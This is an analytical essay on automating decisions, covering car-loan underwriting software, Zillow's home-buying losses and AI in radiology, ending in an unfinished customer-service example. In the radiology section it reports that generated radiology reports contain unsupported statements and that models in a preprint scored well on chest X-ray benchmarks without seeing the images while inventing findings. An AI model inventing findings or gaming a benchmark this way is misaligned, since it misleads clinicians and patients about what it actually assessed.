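Defaults in this lender's data were rare at first, rose until about 24 months after the loan began and then fell. A lender that waited for every loan to finish would always be judging decisions that were years old. The researchers instead estimated the profit on each unfinished loan as

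expected profit = Σ q(d) × [payments before month d + recovery] + (1 − Σ q(d)) × all payments − amount invested

where q(d) is the probability that the borrower defaults in month d, recovery is what the lender gets back after a default, partly by selling the car, and later sums count at their present value. Suppose a lender invests $10,000 and would receive $13,500 if the borrower repaid in full. There is a 20% chance of a default in month 12, after which payments and recovery come to $7,500. The expected profit is 0.2 × $7,500 + 0.8 × $13,500 − $10,000, or $2,300. If the true chance of default is 25%, the profit falls to $2,000. With these invented numbers, the lender would lose money only if the chance of default exceeded 58%.

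Held-back loans from the same years can't show whether the model will still work on next year's borrowers.

### Machine against human underwriters

Jansen and colleagues studied one of the ten largest US car lenders. In 2013 the lender launched software that could make the whole underwriting decision, but it kept its human underwriters and assigned each application at random, with equal probability, to the software or a human. Jansen and colleagues report in conference slides that about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans, since the lender rejected some applicants and lost others to rival lenders' bids. The borrowers were risky, paying an average interest rate of about 19%, and about 23% of the loans in the sample defaulted.

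The human underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit on the amount invested, before the lender's running costs. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a relative decrease of 6.8%, even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher on average.

According to the published abstract, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but software did better on risky and complex ones. Incentives were probably part of the reason. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters, who had to outbid other lenders, made many loans just below that limit. Among loans just below it, the software's were 8 percentage points less likely to default within 36 months than the underwriters'.

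Only about 19,000 of the 140,000 loans had reached the end of their original term, so the overall profit figure depends partly on the researchers' forecasts. But on those 19,000 loans alone, the software's advantage was similar, at 2.5 points of profit. The lender randomised applications rather than loans, so the software's higher prices may have changed the mix of borrowers who took loans. Allowing for differences in borrowers, cars and dealers reduces the advantage only slightly, to 2.4 points.

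The experiment compared software alone with people alone, so it did not test human review of the software's decisions. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer to testing this, with an experiment in which a random half of a group of business lenders could use a slider to adjust a machine-generated credit score. Jansen and colleagues summarise the result as a small improvement over the machine's recommendations. A reviewer may therefore still catch some errors, but applying the review rule also requires knowing what the reviewer costs.

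### When old loans stop resembling new ones

The software in the experiment worked in a stable period. Models that predict default did much worse on the subprime mortgages (home loans to riskier borrowers) that US lenders made before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders increasingly securitized these loans, pooling many of them and selling investors claims on the payments. Investors saw only some facts about each borrower, such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio.

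Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied such loans from 1997 to 2006. As securitization grew, lenders began setting interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors, ignoring others that were relevant to whether the borrower would repay. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, reposted in Data Badger's *Great Title* (2009), a model fitted when securitization was low later predicted too few defaults. The errors were concentrated among borrowers with little paperwork, low credit scores or large loans relative to the home's value, for whom the unreported facts had mattered most.

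An invented example shows how this can happen with no change in credit scores. Of 100 applicants with the same score, 50 have secure jobs and default 5% of the time, while 50 have insecure jobs and default 25% of the time. A loan officer who asks about jobs turns away 40 of the second group. Of the 60 who get loans, five default, a rate of 8.3%, and a model that uses only the score learns that rate. If the officer then stops asking, all 100 get loans and 15% default. The scores are still accurate, but the same score now goes with a higher default rate among borrowers.

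In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Rajan says a fundamental cause of the models' failure was that they did not account for these changed incentives. Falling house prices also contributed, so the changed incentives may not explain most of the losses. The lending was not fully automated either, since people made many of the loans and investors used the models to judge them. But any automated lender has the same weakness. The meaning of standardized inputs can change while their format stays the same, so they give less protection than they appear to.

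The pandemic tested automated lending more directly. Khoei compared car loans approved by software with those approved by people, before and after the pandemic began. Nissan's and Volkswagen's lending arms were much more likely to let software decide once a borrower's FICO score passed certain cutoffs. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are similar, so differences in their later defaults should reflect whether software or a person decided. Khoei found no significant difference before the pandemic. After it began, the software's loans were more likely to default, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

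The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months, so the last estimate is more than five times the average rate. Passing a cutoff raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 percentage points. The method scales up the raw difference to allow for that, which also magnifies any error.

Khoei also compared lenders that used only software with lenders that used both software and human underwriters. Defaults rose at the software-only lenders, mostly among borrowers with low incomes, low scores or large loans. In the earlier experiment, software did best with risky borrowers. During the pandemic, human underwriters could cut the size and length of loans and allow for layoffs in an applicant's industry. They could also discount credit scores, which were inflated while lenders let borrowers postpone payments.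 Lenders that used both methods sent only somewhat more loans to their underwriters, who had little spare time, and hiring was slow. A lender that keeps a small human team for emergencies may be unable to expand it during one.

### How Zillow priced and bought houses

Zillow became known for its Zestimates, automated estimates of what almost any US home is worth. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, did light repairs and resold them. Zillow planned to make money by charging for speed and convenience, not by betting on prices.

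At first, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, local estate agents priced each house, Zillow compared their price with the software's, and a team in Seattle vetted the offer. Under Rich Barton, who became chief executive nine months after the business started, Zillow cut back these checks so that offers would go out faster and cost less to prepare.

In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast, so its offers were too low and it bought fewer houses than it wanted. It raised its offers in the second quarter. Views by the Bay (2021), a blog post that appears to reproduce a newspaper report, describes offers well above the market value estimated by either the algorithm or Zillow's analysts. The aim was to catch up with a rival, Opendoor, and staff called the plan Project Ketchup. Zillow bought about 3,800 houses in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third.

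Zillow Offers was therefore never fully automated. Managers removed much of the review that could have lowered the price of an individual house, then raised the software's prices on many houses at once. That increase was a single large decision, much like Knight Capital's installation of new code on its router.

On 18 October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy houses and blamed a lack of renovation capacity. Two weeks later, news broke that it was offering about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The next day, 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut its workforce by about a quarter.

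Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240–265 million of losses in the fourth. At the top of that range, the total would be $569 million, or about $30,000 per house by Bloomberg Businessweek's count. In its annual report, Zillow gave a lower write-down of $407.9 million for all of 2021, plus $71.2 million in impairment and restructuring costs. Barton told investors the houses had sold faster and at better prices than expected, RISMedia (2022) reported.

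### Forecast error or bad management?

Barton blamed the forecasts. On a call with investors on the day of the closure, Zillow (2021) said it had meant to be a "market maker", a firm that buys and resells quickly for a small margin. This required forecasting prices three to six months ahead and staying within 2% of breaking even. The result went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5–7% in the fourth. On a house at Zillow's average sale price for the year, $387,600, the target allowed a gain or loss of about $7,750, but the results amounted to a gain of about $22,000 and then an expected loss of between $19,000 and $27,000.

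Bloomberg Businessweek's sources, who included current and former employees and competitors, blamed the way Zillow used the software more than the software itself. There is some evidence for this. Redfin, a competitor, had begun making more conservative offers in March, so some of the danger was visible at the time. A Bank of America analysis in Fortune (2021) found that Zillow seemed to have bought most heavily just as sales were peaking. For houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000, annual growth in the number sold dropped from 48% in May to about 3%.

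Both accounts are probably right in part. The models underestimated prices in the spring, and management corrected the error with a large increase in offers shortly before the market cooled. Zillow got feedback within a few months that its offers had been too low. This was true of the spring market, but Zillow applied that feedback to houses it would sell in the autumn.

### Sellers accept the offers that are too high

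Zillow also faced adverse selection, which would have been a problem even in a calm market. In adverse selection, the better-informed side decides which deals go ahead, so those deals are worse than average for the other side. House owners know about noisy neighbours, awkward layouts and damp, and Mind Matters (2021) argues that they can take advantage of software that mostly lacks this information.

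Suppose every house is worth $400,000 and the software's offer is equally likely to be 5% too low, exactly right or 5% too high. On average the offers are correct. But if owners know what their house is worth and refuse anything less, Zillow buys only at the right price or at 5% too much, and overpays by an average of 2.5%, or $10,000. If Zillow lowers every offer by 3%, owners accept only the offers that are still 2% too high, so it buys half as many houses and still overpays.

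The business can make money only if some owners will accept less in return for a quick and certain sale. If they will take up to 4% less, Zillow's lowered offers get it houses at 3% below value as well as at 2% above, and on average it pays 0.5% less than they are worth. Profit then depends on whether owners will give up more for convenience than the software's errors cost Zillow. In its filings, Zillow reported a median error of about 7% for the Zestimate on homes not on the market, although its offers used more information than the Zestimate did.

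Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer ended up selling to Zillow. But Inman (2021) repeated a southern California employee's claim that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50–60%. The employee may have meant one region over a short period. Either way, a sudden rise in acceptances is useful feedback, because it comes within days and may mean that offers have become too generous. But Zillow was trying to buy more houses, so the same rise also looked like success.

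Lenders face adverse selection too. Several of them bid for each car loan, and the one that most underestimates the borrower's risk is likely to win. But the lender in the experiment had records of the loans it had won, so its past default rates already included the effect of this selection. Data on ordinary house sales don't include the effect of owners choosing whether to accept a computer's offer.

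### Prices move while the house sits unsold

Mistakes about individual houses partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but a fall in the market affects every house at once, like the correlated errors in stock trading.

The amount at risk depends on how much a firm buys before it learns the outcome. According to records analysed by Bloomberg, the median time Zillow held a house before selling it rose from about 50 days for houses sold in March to 84 days in October. At its third-quarter pace, Zillow would have bought about 8,800 houses in 84 days, worth some $3.4 billion at its average sale price. Misjudging the market by 5% on that many houses would cost about $170 million. At the second quarter's slower pace, it would have bought about 3,500 houses in the same time.

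Buying quickly also lengthened the delay. Zillow could not find enough workers to renovate its houses, so they took longer to sell and Zillow paid more in interest, tax and insurance. When KeyBanc analysts examined a set of Zillow's listings, two-thirds had asking prices below what Zillow had paid, by 4.5% on average. Stopping didn't end the losses, because Zillow still had to complete purchases it had already agreed to, and it expected its stock of houses to keep growing until the end of the year.

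### What the other buyers did

Firms in related businesses had already limited their reliance on software. The Real Deal (2021) reported that Orchard, which lends people money against the value of their current home, used software for about 70% of its valuations. People handled the rest, including homes with too few similar sales nearby. Orchard's chief executive, Court Cunningham, said the system had to distinguish confident valuations from uncertain ones. Many car lenders divide the work the same way.

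Orchard, Knock and FlyHomes also offered a less risky product, cash that let a customer buy a home before getting a mortgage. Their money was tied up for weeks instead of months, which left less time for a forecast to go wrong.

Opendoor, which Zillow had been trying to catch, kept making algorithmic offers for longer than Zillow Offers did. But it is unclear how much human review Opendoor now uses, so its survival is weak evidence that software can buy houses alone.

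### What can stand in for fast feedback

On the scale set out earlier, the two decisions score as follows.

| Condition | Car loan | Zillow house purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | Partly met | Partly met |
| High volume | Met | Partly met |
| Small bounded loss | Partly met | Not met |
| Fast outcome feedback | Not met | Partly met |
| Standardized inputs | Met | Partly met |

A lender can't lose more on a loan than the amount lent plus the cost of collecting it, but that may be thousands of dollars, so lending only partly meets the loss condition. Automated car lending is a counterexample to the list of conditions, because several large lenders have kept it going for years with one condition unmet. Zillow's house buying did better than lending on feedback but worse on three other conditions, so its failure fits the list.

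The lender's records of past decisions probably made up for slow feedback. They were more useful than Zillow's data because they came from the same decision, made on the same kind of customer, and included the results. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference, since Zillow's database covered more than 135 million homes, and Barton said the company had tested its plan on historical data in countless simulations.

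Those records help only while the relation between inputs and results is stable. That relation changed for subprime mortgages when lenders stopped asking questions, for car loans when the pandemic began, and for house prices in 2021. When feedback takes two years, a lender can make two years of bad loans before it has full evidence of the change. Missed payments give an earlier warning, and acceptance rates could have given Zillow one.

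A third substitute is to limit how much is at stake before the results come in. The car lender used its software for a random half of applications and left the rest to people, so it could compare the two methods while keeping half its loans under the old one. Zillow, by contrast, more than doubled its purchases in one quarter. Each car loan also puts less money at stake than a house purchase. The average new-car loan in Khoei's wider sample was about $31,000, a twelfth of the price of Zillow's average house, and borrowers repay some of it every month.

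The profit margin matters as much. A lender that earns 26% on its investment can misjudge defaults by several percentage points and still make money, while Zillow had planned for results within 2% of breaking even. The lender's customers pay for that margin through interest rates of about 19%.

The ability to change prices or stop explains less of the difference between the two cases, because both firms had it. Khoei cites research showing that online lenders to small businesses cut or halted lending in March 2020, when their models became unreliable. Those that kept lending raised interest rates on automated loans. Zillow could also change its offers overnight, and did so to raise them. Being able to stop helps only if someone has a reason to stop that doesn't come from the model, and neither stopping nor changing prices affects the terms of loans or purchases already made.

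Fast feedback is therefore not necessary, but a firm without it needs outcomes from the same kind of decision, a margin wide enough to absorb errors, and a limit on how much it commits before the next results arrive. A firm can have all three and still not detect that conditions have changed. The human underwriters in Khoei's data apparently noticed a change within months by using information that was not on the application form.

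## Radiology: suited to automation, yet radiologists were not replaced

Car lenders let software decide although they wait two years to learn which loans go bad. Hospitals can also wait two years to learn that someone misread a scan, but they have kept a person in charge of almost every scan. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read and report on X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most.

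Ten years after the prediction, the United States has about 10% more radiologists, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology residencies, the hospital training after medical school, offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. That article gives a lower average income, $520,000, probably from the previous year's survey.

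These figures describe the occupation, not whether software reads scans alone, and either could have changed without the other. A hospital could let software read every scan and still need its radiologists for other work. It could also keep a radiologist involved in every scan but employ half as many radiologists, if software made each of them twice as fast. The five-condition claim is only about who makes the decision. Hinton has since said that he was speaking purely about image analysis, which limits his prediction to the decision too.

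### How reading a scan scores

Radiology looked well suited to automation because scans are digital files and hospitals produce large numbers of them. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and could classify a scan in under a second.

The other conditions look worse. One example is the screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms. The result can wait for days, and a missed cancer can kill her. Follow-up tests reveal a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may not be found until she develops symptoms or has her next screening two or three years later.

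The table below compares mammograms with emergency head scans, where delay matters more, and with photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these eye photographs to check people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that can blind them. Software already reads some of the photographs on its own.

| Condition | Screening mammogram | Emergency head scan | Diabetic eye photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
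| Need for speed | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| High volume | Met | Met | Met |
| Small bounded loss | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Fast outcome feedback | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Standardized inputs | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

A missed case on an eye photograph does slightly less harm because the disease usually advances slowly and patients come back for regular checks, so the next check may catch it.

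Good benchmarks don't make up for slow feedback. A benchmark compares a model's answers with diagnoses that are already known, and its creators usually leave out ambiguous cases and blurred images. Benchmarks may not measure people well either. Works in Progress cites a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a test set was essentially unrelated to their accuracy on real patients.

Given these scores, the claim implies that people will keep reading mammograms, and they have. A screening programme cannot make up for a missed cancer the way a lender can cover its defaults with interest.

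### Accuracy in other hospitals

A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply its training data, according to Works in Progress. Hospitals use different scanners and record results differently. Developers often don't test for this drop. Among models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because staples leave bright streaks on the image. The format of the input stays the same while its meaning changes, as happened with credit scores in the subprime mortgage boom.

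Most models perform only one task on one type of scan, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

Generative models, which write a whole draft report, escape that limit but make things up. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong estimates that 15–20% of generated reports contain unsupported statements, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. The rate ranged from 5% to 55% across four models she compared. Hong expects developers to solve the problem very soon, and her estimates predate the current models. Higher benchmark scores alone would not show that they had solved it. Futurism's *America's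 Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* (2026) describes a Stanford preprint in which leading models did well on chest X-ray benchmarks without being given the X-rays, and invented findings to justify their answers.

Software's poor accuracy in new settings is a good reason not to automate radiology as a whole. It is a weaker explanation for why radiologists still read nearly every mammogram, because software has performed well on mammograms across many hospitals.

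### Who pays when the software is wrong

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, requires more evidence for software that works alone than for software that helps a physician. To sell an assistive tool, a developer has to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. For an autonomous tool, the developer must also show that it will refuse any scan it isn't competent to read, such as a blurred image or one from an unusual scanner. The FDA asks for this because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, a weakness that Knight Capital's router shared. A developer who retrains a model must also apply for approval again.

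Payment rules give US hospitals another reason to keep the radiologist. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. If F is the part of the fee that the hospital would lose without a physician, the review rule becomes

p × d × L + F > c + w

If F were $40 and the radiologist's time cost $30 (both invented numbers), the hospital would gain by paying for the reading even if the radiologist never caught an error. But payment can't be the whole explanation, because European screening programmes have also kept people reading mammograms, and these rules don't apply to them.

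Liability affects hospitals in both places. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and Works in Progress quotes standard insurance wording that covers only interpretations "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". Insurers worry that a broken algorithm could harm many patients at once. Fergus Gleeson, a radiologist at the University of Oxford's hospitals, told a European congress that the clinician who acts on an algorithm's output, not the company that developed it, is responsible if something goes wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026) reports his view that attempts to hold the developer liable would rarely succeed in court.

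Software that reads eye photographs on its own is a counterexample to the common claim that a named person must answer for each diagnosis. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages that result from the software's misclassifications, provided that they used it exactly as the FDA's label prescribes. The clinics needed someone willing to pay for those damages. A company will probably promise to do so only where it can estimate how often it will have to pay.

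### What the mammography trials tested

The strongest evidence for removing a reader comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

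The trial's final results compare rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. AusDoc's headline, that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, overstates the result, because the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

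Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. Calculating from sensitivity and the number of interval cancers, those found in the two years after screening, gives about 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. This agrees with the 29% increase that Lund University reports. But interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or about one for every seven extra cancers found at screening. The other six would have appeared later or might never have done any harm, and finding a harmless cancer also raises sensitivity. However, much of the gain is probably real, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

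In MASAI, at least one person read every mammogram, and the same will be true in the UK's EDITH trial. The trial's registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. One group gets the usual two readers. In the second, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first one missed. In the third, AI sorts mammograms by risk, and one or two people read each, as in MASAI. EDITH has no results yet. Enrolment was due to run from May 2026 to November 2028, and the final analysis needs more than three years of follow-up to count interval cancers.

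Studies of old scans go further than the trials. Imperial College London reports that Google's AI, tested as a second reader on 115,973 past scans from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 exams. If radiologists saw only the scans that software rated high-risk, they would have about 70% less to read, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers it now finds.

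Under the review rule, this trade is closer than it sounds. If seven in ten exams go unread and radiologists now find five cancers per 1,000 women, as in the MASAI control group, the software would clear one findable cancer in about 5,000 unread exams. If the two human readings of an exam together cost $20 (an invented figure), finding that cancer would cost about $100,000. People should keep reading these exams if missing the cancer does more than $100,000 of harm. Some women whose cancer was missed would lose little because the next screening would find it in time, while others would die of it. A hospital that counts only its own malpractice payouts will set the harm lower than the patient would.

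### Is a radiologist with AI better than AI alone?

The case for keeping a radiologist alongside accurate software is that each catches some of what the other misses. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which software detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90%. He expects the radiologist to find some of the 5% that the software misses, because people and machines make different mistakes.

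The radiologist can also make things worse, by dismissing nodules that the software got right. Let s be the share of nodules that the software detects, r the share of those that the radiologist wrongly dismisses, and d the share of the software's misses that the radiologist catches. Together they detect

s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × d

which is more than s only if (1 − s) × d > s × r. With s at 95%, d must be more than 19 times r. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses 2% of the correct detections has to catch 38% of the misses just to break even. At 99%, d would have to be 99 times r, which is impossible if r is 2%. This leaves out the radiologist's other job of removing false alarms, which may matter more in screening, where about 97% of mammograms are normal.

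Whether radiologists pass this test is uncertain. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI did better than pairs of radiologists, but the trial did not test AI alone. Most evidence on how people use such software concerns much cruder tools. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of US mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

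A 2004 experiment suggests why. Twenty specialists read mammograms with the software's prompts and found barely half the cancers, while a different group read the same films without prompts and found 68%. The gap was widest on cancers the software had missed, which suggests readers took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clean. Here d depended on the software, because readers caught fewer of the cancers it missed than they would have caught unaided.

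Better software might not fix this, because people check less carefully when a tool is usually right. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, proposes tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software. If the software is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts its answer 99% of the time, a supervisor should talk to them. This gives a rough check on d without waiting years for outcomes. Training might also help, but more than a quarter of the physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey said they had received none on AI.

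### Where no doctor reads the image

Counts of approved devices are a poor guide to how many work alone. Works in Progress reports that the FDA has cleared over 700 radiology models. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports 1,430 AI devices of all kinds up to December 2025, 76% of them in radiology, or about 1,090. The lower figure probably comes from an earlier edition of the FDA's list. Almost all of these devices assist a physician. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a request for a lighter approval route, also for assistive tools.

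The eye-photograph software, IDx-DR, received FDA authorisation in April 2018 and was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It works in primary care, where there is usually no eye specialist. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the clinic must supply two photographs that meet a minimum resolution and are centred on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. If glare or poor focus spoils a photograph, the software stops and refers the patient to a specialist.

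The Lithuanian company Oxipit got a European certificate in March 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it is highly confident that they are normal. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, explains that some people doubted the approval because Oxipit at first published the wrong document as proof. Hardian Health checked the right one and found it valid. Oxipit estimated that ChestLink could automate 15–40% of daily reporting, according to DOTmed, but this figure does not measure actual use. The imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

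The newest case is Vara, a Berlin company that in September 2026 won the first European certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. All other mammograms still go to at least one radiologist. Vara cites the PRAIM study, in which radiologists at 12 German sites found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. But PRAIM tested AI as an aid to two human readers, and the radiologists chose when to use it, so the study provides little evidence about mammograms that no radiologist reads.

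In all these cases the software does only the easy part of the work. It clears a scan or refers it to a radiologist, much as lending software approves simple applications and refers the rest. The software can therefore refer scans it isn't suited to read, and people make the hardest decisions. This doesn't improve feedback, because a cancer that the software wrongly clears stays hidden as long as one that a radiologist misses.

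Vara says that watching for changes after installation mattered more for approval than the quality of the algorithms. Its monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full human reading when they move outside set limits. Some of these measures can take months to show a problem. At five cancers per 1,000 women, a site that screens 2,000 women a month should find ten cancers, give or take about three by chance. Distinguishing a one-fifth drop in detection from chance takes about 100 expected cancers, or roughly ten months of screening. Changes in equipment or in the software's scores could reveal a problem sooner. Vara presents the monitoring as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of such devices from August 2028, but no human reviews a cleared mammogram before the result goes out.

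The five conditions can't explain why fully automated decisions came to eye photographs eight years before mammograms, since the two score almost the same. The eye software differed in having a narrow approved use, a maker willing to accept liability for its errors, and no specialist on site to displace. European approval alone changes little, because national guidelines decide whether screening programmes may use Vara's new mode, and the company doesn't expect them to start immediately.

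### Why the number of radiologists grew

Two popular explanations for why the profession is doing well don't depend on whether software could read scans alone. The first is that reading scans is a small part of the job. In a 2012 study at three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest overseeing scans, teaching and talking to other doctors, among other things. A reader of Works in Progress objected that the total time includes meals, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures, which many radiologists don't do. A typical radiologist probably spends a larger share than that on reading scans.

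Even taken at face value, the 36% figure means that hospitals could manage with about a third fewer radiologists if software did all the reading and demand stayed the same. So the explanation works only if demand grows.

Demand for medical imaging has grown after automation before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Digital systems also roughly halved the time emergency patients' X-ray reports took, which had been 76 hours or more. Doctors ordered more scans, including whole-body CT for trauma patients, which had been reserved for exceptional cases. Imaging per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and according to Works in Progress, no radiologists lost their jobs.

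If use rises 60% and each radiologist does 27% more, hospitals need 26% more radiologists, but if each does 98% more, they need 19% fewer. These figures come from different countries, so the calculation is only illustrative. Productivity gains preserve jobs only where demand grows at least as fast. Scanners also got faster in those years, which would have raised demand even if reading had not changed.

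This has not yet been tested, because AI has saved radiologists little time. In a trial with nearly 12,000 chest X-rays, an AI assistant cut the average reading time from 189 seconds to 160. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says that tools which flag findings can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to check each flag. One 2024 estimate put the share of radiologists using any AI at 48%. US radiologists' caseloads still rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the rise to AI making scans cheaper and faster, but an ageing population and wider insurance coverage probably contributed more.

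### The dispute over AI-only reading

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, told a panel that hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* describes his plan, in which software would read mammograms first and radiologists would check only those it marked abnormal. He expects major savings and wider access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital on tight margins, called the idea a game-changer.

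David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center network, said on the same panel that the AI his hospitals use is better than people. He said that when it calls a mammogram normal in a woman not considered high-risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. In MASAI's control group, about 67 women in every 10,000 were diagnosed with cancer at screening or later within two years, so a test that called every mammogram normal would have been wrong about 67 times in 10,000. Two radiologists reading together missed about 18 of the 67. Lubarsky's figure is far lower, but he may be counting only the misses that a radiologist would have spotted on the same image.

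Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*. Each side has an interest, since Katz pays radiologists and the others are radiologists. Radiologists don't all agree, though. At the RSNA's 2025 meeting, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI can report chest X-rays alone, because doctors no longer rely on them for diagnosis. In an informal poll, 31.6% sided with him and 68.4% with his opponent, Warren Gefter, who thinks current models are too unreliable.

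Suhail's objection applies to radiologists too, because they also miss cancers and patients die as a result. The question is whether software alone would miss more, and how many more. Katz's argument also has a gap. US hospitals usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so his plan would leave the cleared ones with no human reader, which MASAI did not test. AJMC's *Change is Coming* quotes the trial's lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that the results might justify using AI to relieve overworked radiologists so that they can do other clinical work. Even if Katz is right about mammograms, they are only part of radiology, and software that clears normal ones can't replace the people who read everything else.

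A trial could settle whether low-risk mammograms need a radiologist by having no radiologist read them in one group. EDITH, with 660,000 women, could have included such a group, but its design requires at least one person to read every image.

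## Customer service: whether language models remove the need for standardized inputs

Hospital scans reach software in known digital formats, while customers write to a company however they like. For a long time this kept much of customer service from being automated, even though it has plenty of volume and most single mistakes do little harm. Language models can read what customers write, so they seem to remove the need for standardized inputs, one of the five conditions, although fixed formats did more than make information readable.

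### One complaint in two systems

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop: "I ordered two blue mugs for my sister. One came smashed and the other is green, but she likes the green one, so I'd just like my money back for the broken one." Each mug cost $14.

Conventional software can't act on the customer's paragraph, because its rules refer to fields such as the order number, item, quantity, reason and remedy. A person has to fill in those fields, either the customer on a web form or a clerk who reads the email. Here the entries are one mug, "arrived damaged" and "refund". The program then applies rules its developers wrote in advance. If the order belongs to this customer, arrived within the past 30 days and has had no earlier refund, the program automatically returns $14 to the card.

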